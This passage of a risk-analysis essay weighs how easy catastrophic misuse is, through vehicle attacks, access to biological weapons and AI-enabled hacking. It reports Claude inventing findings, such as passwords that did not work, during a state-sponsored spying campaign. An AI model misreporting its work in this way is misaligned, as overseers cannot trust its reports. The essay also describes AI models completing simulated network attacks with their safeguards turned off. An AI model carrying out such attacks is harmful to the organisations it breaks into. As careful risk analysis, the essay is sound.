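Cars and lorries have been widely available for decades, so changes in access can hardly explain why attackers suddenly began driving them into crowds. *‘I did my bit’* (Miller and Hayward, 2019) presents a database of about 120 such attacks from 1999 to 2017. They were rare and scattered until 2014. A wave followed in Israel and the West Bank, peaking in 2015, and then a second in Europe and North America. In 2016, vehicle attacks caused just over half of all deaths from terrorism in the West.

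The press often blamed propaganda, but the Western wave began more than four years after an al-Qaeda magazine recommended the method in 2010, and fewer than a thousand British internet addresses had downloaded the article. Islamic State's two articles appeared in 2016 and 2017, after the worst attack. Miller and Hayward also consider whether better security elsewhere had pushed terrorists towards softer targets, as the metal detectors may have done. They see some merit in this explanation, but it does not easily account for a surge in 2016, because governments had been protecting airports and city centres since the 1970s.

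Their own explanation is imitation. They draw on Gabriel Tarde, a late nineteenth-century French social theorist, who thought that people constantly absorb and adapt one another's behaviour and that newspapers let it spread between strangers. Imitation would explain why the attackers included jihadists, far-right extremists and people with no political aim. In June 2017 a man from Cardiff drove a van at worshippers near a London mosque, killing one. He had shown no earlier interest in extremism and said he was avenging the London Bridge attack, in which three Islamic State supporters had also used a van.

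In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Into the Crowd* (2025), Rodde and Olmstead similarly infer that a deadly and heavily reported attack predicts further ones better than any appeal from a leader does. They count 18 terrorist vehicle attacks in the West between January 2014 and March 2025, which killed 152 people. In September 2014 an Islamic State spokesman called on supporters to use cars. One did so within weeks, but the next attack did not come until January 2016. An attacker killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, and another killed 12 in Berlin that December. Seven attacks followed in 2017, the most in any year.

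With so few attacks, it is hard to separate imitation from a temporary increase in the number of willing people. Islamic State was most active in the West during the same years, and vehicle attacks declined as the group weakened. Cities also put up barriers after 2016. Researchers have disputed the idea of contagion, which one critic in 1986 called dangerous and based on dubious science, but Nacos, in *Mass-Mediated Terrorist Contagion*, cites research linking heavy news coverage of violence to copycat attacks. Unlike a growing number of extremists, imitation explains why people with opposed politics, or none, took up the same method at about the same time.

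If imitation was important, many attackers had been overlooking a method that had been available all their lives and that a systematic search would have found without an example. This supports the idea that poor planning limits the harm from ordinary tools, a possibility that terrorist groups' poor record of achieving their aims also raises. But once there was an example, later attackers had less planning to do, because they could see that the method worked and would get attention. Someone who copies a plan hasn't become a better planner, and may be no more dangerous than before once that plan stops working.

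### How much carries over to catastrophe

The deaths in these studies number in the tens or hundreds, or occur one at a time across a country. Catastrophic misuse would kill thousands in a single campaign, usually after months or years of preparation.

Of these results, the finding on gun lethality seems to carry over best to catastrophic misuse, at least in direction. Once an attack is under way, a more powerful weapon will tend to kill more people whatever the attacker's motive. In the formula for expected harm, this raises h, the harm from each success. But the Boston attackers already had their guns, while someone who wants a weapon that can kill thousands has to find or make one, and competence can matter a great deal at that stage.

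The suicide findings depend on crises being short, so they apply less to a group that is prepared to work for a year. Delay would make few of its members quit, because most people who give up easily would have left already. Another obstacle might still stop the group, but by adding a step at which it could fail, as in the chain model, rather than by giving a crisis time to pass. Those who persist are also likely to be better than average at planning, and so at getting round the obstacle.

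Sri Lanka's earlier experience is more relevant to a weapon that becomes very easy to use. As toxic pesticides spread, suicide attempts that people might have survived became fatal, and the suicide rate nearly tripled. A mass-casualty weapon that was easy enough to use could make brief destructive moods dangerous in the same way. How much this would add to the risk is unknown, since a passing wish to kill thousands of strangers must be far rarer than a suicidal crisis.

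Substitution matters less at this scale because few tools can kill thousands of people. Suppose someone has a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people with one method, and controls make him switch to one with an even chance of killing 10. The expected toll falls from 100 deaths to 5, although he is now much more likely to kill somebody. A count of attacks would not reflect this benefit, because one attack has fully replaced the other. Well-resourced groups may have a deadlier alternative. A control on biology alone, such as screening DNA orders, might not have prevented Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack, which used a chemical weapon.

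To imitate an attack, people need an example they can follow. The attacks of 11 September 2001 received more publicity than any vehicle attack, but no terrorist attack since has killed as many people, perhaps because the plot was hard to copy and airlines soon made it harder. A first successful attack with an easily copied weapon could be much more dangerous, because everyone willing to carry out such an attack would learn which of the many possible plans to try.

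## How accessible biological weapons capability is

Biological weapons worry Bostrom most. Making and using one requires information, materials and services, hands-on skill, and a way to deliver it. Information and many materials have become far easier to get over the past 25 years. The evidence on skill is mixed, and there is very little evidence on delivery.

### What has become cheaper

The cost of reading DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of writing it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, roughly a 200,000-fold drop. A synthetic gene cost several dollars per base (one letter of the genetic code) in the early 2000s and around ten cents per base by the late 2010s.

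Cheap sequencing has mainly made information easier to get. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has made the genetic recipes for biological agents widely available, and basic laboratory kits now cost a few hundred dollars online. Cheap synthesis has made materials easier to get, since a laboratory can order DNA that it once had to extract from a living organism. But Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed even though the group had plenty of money, so price was not what held it back.

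Biological software has become more plentiful too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Many of these are specialist programs, so they probably help trained biologists more than beginners. But anyone can ask a general chatbot a question in ordinary language.

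In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that chatbots make research, planning and sourcing easier, but points out that most of the later steps are physical. She argues that if the process has seven steps, each with an even chance of success, help with a few of them would leave the overall odds extremely low. That is true for one person, but if AI raised the chance of success at four of the seven steps from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 to about 5 per cent. Whether that is still low enough depends on how many people try.

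Researchers have published less on delivery than on the other requirements, for good reason. Olvera describes it as a separate engineering problem that laboratory studies leave out. Agents also differ most in this requirement. An agent that does not spread between people has to reach every victim directly, so a large attack needs a large and reliable means of dispersal. A contagious agent needs much less, but the attacker then depends on how it spreads, which Montague considers the hardest thing to get right. Neither cheap DNA nor a better chatbot obviously removes these difficulties.

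### Why money and documents were not enough

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, is the best-known argument for the importance of tacit knowledge. It compares the large American and Soviet weapons programmes with smaller efforts by Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. These programmes had money, trained scientists and, in some cases, detailed instructions from people who had already succeeded, but they often achieved much less than those resources would suggest. By her account, a Soviet plant that received written procedures from another site still needed years and experienced staff from elsewhere to make them work.

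Her explanation is that much of the necessary knowledge is held by teams rather than recorded in documents. Colleagues learn it by working together, and a programme loses it when they leave. Secrecy makes this worse, because separating staff to prevent leaks also prevents them from learning from one another's mistakes. If she is right, a small clandestine group is badly placed even when it can afford all the materials and equipment it needs.

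In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty, and they estimate how long each kind takes to learn. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
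| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the last of these is a real barrier but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms.

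The figures show that people can learn laboratory work when they have teachers and equipment, but they are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. They also give some reason to doubt that basic skill is the main thing missing. At the 2022 rate, American universities would produce about 1.3 million biology graduates in a decade, so either very few of them are willing to commit mass murder or the task requires more than a biology degree usually provides.

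Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. States wanted weapons they could make in bulk, store for long periods and rely on in war. A terrorist might settle for something much cruder, so a state programme's failure to meet its own targets doesn't prove that a less ambitious group would fail. A group that wanted to kill thousands would presumably need something in between.

### Buying or automating the skill

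Commercial services and automation could weaken Ouagrham-Gormley's argument by letting people use tacit knowledge they don't have. A contract laboratory's customers, for example, pay for its staff's experience. The skill barrier then becomes partly a matter of permission, because the staff can refuse the work. The protection this provides depends on whether they ask what the work is for.

Automated laboratories may reduce the number of people who could refuse to help with weapons work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in everyday language into experiments and run the instruments. People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells or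 animals. They show that a person can request an experiment without having the expertise to carry it out, but Turner notes that the work does not establish that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports similar progress on a standard set of tasks that combine biology with software. Leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. Someone had to supply the robot, so for now automation seems to help people who already have access to a well-equipped laboratory more than a determined amateur without one.

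### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public test so far of whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half of the 153 came from biological subjects. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone.

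Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Nobody was allowed to help them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Together, these tasks resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

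Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is small enough to be chance. AI may have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on this task, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

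Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated a 1.4-fold uplift in the chance of completing a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less reliable than one planned in advance.

The range includes a modest hindrance, no effect and a more than doubled chance of success. It makes a very large average uplift, such as a fivefold improvement at each task, unlikely for beginners using the chatbots of mid-2025, but it does not rule out gains that would matter. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

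Small gains could also compound. In a chain of six independent steps, a 1.4-fold uplift at each step would make overall success about eight times as likely. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the same model's estimate of the uplift for the full three-task sequence was only 1.3-fold. But an attack would also require tasks that the trial left out, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. The participants also never had to connect the tasks into a single project.

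The result surprised people who had studied the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters beforehand what share of each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Some were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
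| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But the trial also provides evidence that tacit knowledge is not a general barrier. Growing human cells requires careful sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy. People usually learn these skills from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI succeeded.

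### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Far more people failed at assembling DNA than at growing cells, and part of the DNA task could be done at a computer. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts to find out where people went wrong. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for the task as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA that merely included the right ones. Only 29 went on to use both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded.

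The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). The 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so the higher figure may overstate how well the whole group would have done. Still, about half of those who tried failed before manual skill could make much difference, often after a chatbot gave them bad advice.

This affects how long the trial's result will hold, because a better model can correct bad advice but can't steady someone's hands. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and expect later trials to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, although better advice in a transcript doesn't guarantee that a novice will succeed in the lab.

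No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have reported results yet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which staff without laboratory experience attempted a simpler task using a harmless bacterium. The pilot had too few participants to support firm conclusions. The only large experiment therefore used models that are now more than a year old, and models improve every few months.

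### Why written tests give higher scores

AI does far better on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix practical problems in experiments but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. This result dates from early 2025, before the laboratory trial began.

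Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22 per cent for leading experts, 28 per cent for novices with AI, and 55 to 61 per cent for recent models answering alone. The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Across several computer-based biology tests, the study found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9) as novices with only the internet.

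The novices did worse with AI than the AI did alone, so they must have failed to get the right answers from it or rejected some that it gave. In a written test, an expert supplies a precise question with all the relevant details, but a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. This difficulty would exist even if the manual side of laboratory work were easy.

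Practical work adds further obstacles. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the chatbot to examine. People who used the chatbots more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the chatbots, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

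Even as a measure of knowledge, the scores cover only part of what a user might need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks a new model, Beam, among the best on this test, but only on the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the version it uses. The report treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge and does not claim it shows whether anyone could carry out an attack. High scores are good evidence that information is no longer a serious obstacle for someone who knows what to ask, but poor evidence about the remaining steps.

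Developers have nevertheless acted on such results. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Under this precautionary standard, a company can strengthen its safeguards without knowing of any novice who has benefited, and a small laboratory trial with an uncertain result would not be enough to reverse that decision.

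### From laboratory success to risk

Test scores and trial results do not give the probability of an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which Luca Righetti wrote in 2025 before helping to run the trial, proposes a way to connect the two. Righetti starts with how many more people would gain a dangerous capability, then uses historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events to estimate how much that would raise the risk. In one of his examples, an AI system gives the capability to a further 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates.

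An increase of that size is a lot to assume. A rough calculation from the trial's counts suggests that mid-2025 AI changed the share of people completing the core tasks by between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. A ten-point increase may be much more realistic for later models or longer training, but the tasks were also easier than making a weapon. The method lets people who disagree about the risk see which assumption they disagree on.

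Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3 per cent before the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Most forecasters left their answer unchanged or lowered it slightly.

The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. This raised the median forecast to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only slightly more than doubled the expected risk. That is plausible if intent, materials and delivery also limit attacks. However, once the forecasters knew the outcome of the actual trial, they predicted that only 7 per cent of people with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.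 Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves on written tests, and they may be doing so here too.

### The floor and the ceiling

Giving a novice the abilities of a trained biologist is a different risk from enabling an expert to do something nobody could do before. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) links each risk to a different type of AI. Language models can explain and guide, so they may lower the barriers for people without expertise. Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genetic sequences, could help raise the "ceiling of harm", the worst damage that a biological agent could do. He thinks that combining the two types could make more harmful agents broadly accessible.

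AI already appears to be extending what the most capable biologists can do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI helped write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and 16 of the designs worked. The researchers were experts with a good laboratory, and they had to make and test their designs to find out which worked.

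Lowering the floor would mostly empower the many weak actors, such as individuals with a grudge and small groups with no trained scientists. A novel design is useless to someone who can't build or test it, so raising the ceiling would mostly empower states, well-funded organisations and skilled insiders. In Sandberg and Nelson's chain model, weak actors become the most likely source of an attack only when few difficult steps remain. The laboratory trial suggests that this point had not been reached by mid-2025.

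Anthropic draws a related distinction between known and novel weapons in its thresholds. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Copying a known weapon takes less invention because someone has already shown that it works. A novel weapon could be worse, since defenders may have no test or treatment for it, but its maker would face the slow trial and error that Montague describes.

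The two distinctions don't match exactly. An expert could use AI to copy a known weapon faster, which neither lowers the floor for beginners nor raises the ceiling. This case may be the most worrying in the near term, because people with some training can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Published trials in physical laboratories have mostly tested novices, so there is little direct evidence of how much AI would help people with some training do lab work.

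The accessibility claim predicts a lower floor, meaning that people need less skill to make a biological weapon. A higher ceiling, meaning that the most capable users can do more harm, doesn't fit neatly with either the accessibility claim or the goal-seeking claim. The tool becomes more destructive, but it may remain usable only by competent people, who could do more harm without planning any better.

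### Screening DNA orders

DNA order screening is a deliberate barrier, whereas most of the barriers so far are accidents of nature or engineering. The supplier compares an order with databases of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and wants the law to require it. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that does it can lose business to one that doesn't.

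Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers who screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework.

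The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A government standards agency will test the screening systems, and new benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

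It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could change it. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one of them, S. 3741, in January 2026 (summarised in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not passed one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that access to the American market may lead foreign suppliers to screen as well.

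Nobody seems to have published a reliable measurement of how much of the world's supply is screened. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, say they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They aim to keep would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, which is a good reason not to publish detailed results.

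Screening also has technical gaps. Comparing a sequence with a database works best when it resembles a known one, and AI can produce sequences that do not. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who points out that many benchtop DNA synthesizers are already in use and that laboratories can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

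Screening DNA orders probably does most to stop people with few resources and little skill, who depend on commercial suppliers and would struggle to get round a refusal. A state with its own laboratories has little need to order DNA. The value of screening therefore depends largely on how much of the danger comes from weak actors, the question that divided Montague from those who favour such controls. Monrad and colleagues concede that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They are beginning work on contract laboratories, automated laboratories and physical biological materials, partly so that DNA suppliers are not the only ones who can refuse a request.

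## How accessible offensive hacking capability is

Once someone has written a hacking program, others can copy it for almost nothing, and the copies work as well as the original. The only equipment they need is a computer and an internet connection, which billions of people already have. Hacking therefore depends far less than biological weapons do on scarce materials and equipment, or on suppliers such as DNA companies, which can refuse an order. Attackers mainly need skill and time, and criminals can pay others for much of both.

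### Ability without skill

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security), security expert Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated ability from skill. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but they did understand computers. Hackers looked down on "script kiddies", who ran other people's attack programs with little idea of how they worked. As those programs improved and spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

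Criminals now divide the work. Some sell stolen passwords, and others break into company networks and sell the access. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, often comes from developers who lend it to "affiliates" for a share of the ransom. In the chain model, this market removes steps for each participant. An affiliate doesn't have to write the software or break in, but still has to choose a victim, work inside its network and collect the money without getting caught.

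Schneier also expects easy tools to change who the attackers are. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because the long training that would let someone poison people also instils a code of ethics. People who get the ability from a tool skip that training. This is plausible, but he offers no data, and Aum Shinrikyo's chemist and heart surgeon are counterexamples because both had professional training.

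Skilled attackers also use easy tools. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity team reportedly found hackers attacking the European Commission with a free AI framework that runs attacks largely on its own. Microsoft has since found groups linked to China and North Korea using the same framework. Freely available tools may therefore make strong actors more dangerous, as well as weak ones.

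### What the worst attacks have cost

Hacking has done enormous economic damage, but whether it can kill thousands of people is much less clear. The costs below are rough public estimates, mostly of lost business and repairs.

| Attack | Approximate cost | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Up to $10 billion, very uncertain | A computing student in Manila |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | North Korean state hackers, according to the US and British governments |
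| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Russian military intelligence, according to the same governments |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3 billion | A criminal affiliate using another group's ransomware |

The two attacks of 2017 relied partly on a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, then stolen and published online. This supports the accessibility claim up to a point, because anyone could then get a powerful agency's work for free. But states did the most damage with it. The student and the affiliate are better examples of people without exceptional resources causing losses in the billions.

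Better planning would not necessarily have made the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks worse. WannaCry's operators collected only about $140,000 in ransom. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Much of the damage probably did not benefit the attackers, so more competent attackers might have caused less.

Nobody has linked thousands of deaths to any of these attacks, so none was a catastrophe in the sense used here. But hacking can contribute to deaths. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company delayed test results, and a hospital trust later named the delay as one factor in a patient's death.

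To kill thousands, a cyberattack would probably have to disable something people need to survive, such as electricity, water or many hospitals at once, and keep it disabled. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. Texas officially attributed 246 deaths to a winter storm in February 2021 that left millions of people without power, many of them for days. An outage would presumably have to be longer or more widespread than the one in Texas to kill thousands, and the hackers would have to keep preventing repairs.

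Most criminals also have no reason to attempt a catastrophic attack. Extortionists need victims who can pay, and thieves need a working financial system to spend what they steal. The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026) mentions in passing a $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among recent AI-related incidents, but doesn't explain what AI contributed. Even if the figure is right, a theft of that size need not endanger anyone's life.

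### Tests in simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly AI is improving at hacking. It gives AI models self-contained problems and compares the results with the time a human expert would need. Experts attempted over a third of the problems under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are estimates. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

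AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI's previous estimate, made in November 2025, was eight months. At the newer rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the older one. Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend would have implied.

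AISI can't say exactly how much better the new models are, because they solved nearly all of its longest problems. Only six problems take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI also limits how much computing each attempt can use, which lowers the scores. Without that limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Single problems don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for models to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though it had less computing power than later models. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in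 April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps.

The version AISI tested in April succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before, so it is better evidence of improvement.

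In a chain this long, a small gain at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole chain. If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model would need a 96.3 per cent chance at each to complete the chain three times in ten, and 98.4 per cent to complete it six times in ten. These percentages are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry a step within one attempt. But they may help explain why models can go within a few months from never finishing a long attack to finishing most of the time.

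These ranges are much easier to attack than a well-defended network. The designers build in a route through the network, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. No security staff detect and remove intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In the chain model, a small risk of detection at each retry removed most of the benefit of persistence. An AI model that succeeds by making many easily detected attempts might therefore do far worse against an alert defender.

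### A harder range falls

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no planted route. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

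Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

This result weakens the objection that AI can only follow a path laid out by a test designer, but it doesn't answer the objection about human defenders, because the range had automatic protection software but nobody responding to alerts. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, and one standard Windows protection was also off for technical reasons. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve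 hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More computing power, better supporting software or a human guide might improve on it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security he commonly sees. He does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

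AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A model that can complete an attack alone would clearly help a beginner, if the beginner could use it without safeguards. An expert might mostly gain speed. The tests cannot show which group would gain more, so evidence about actual attackers is also needed.

### Spies and amateurs

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Humans kept strategic control, and BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) adds that they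 stepped in only a handful of times per target. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

Much less skilled people have used AI too. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to write or repair its essential parts without Claude. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical skill had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks.

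| User | What the user supplied | What the AI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored spies, 2025 | Targets, overall direction and a few key decisions | Most of the work of finding weaknesses, getting in and sorting stolen data |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | The business idea and the customers | Most of the technical ability to make the product |
| Low-skilled intruder, 2026 | A motive and a choice of poorly protected devices | Attack plans and tools, and the capacity to work on many targets |

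The spies could presumably have done the work themselves with more people and more time. The ransomware seller apparently could not, so his case is better evidence that AI gives unskilled people new abilities. But other criminals already sold the same kind of product. The intruder of 2026 tended to move on when a target was well protected. His results were broad but shallow, as one would expect from someone with a good tool and little skill.

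These cases are a poor sample of all misuse. Companies can usually see only what people do with their own services, and they choose which cases to publish. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer may never be noticed. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from Anthropic itself, and it measures the AI's share of the work, not how much worse the spies would have done without it.

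Attacks became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. PTI's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) describes AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's welfare department. Canada did not identify its attackers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were amateurs or a foreign intelligence service. Canadian officials said many of the techniques and weaknesses were already well known, and AI helped attackers find and use them faster.

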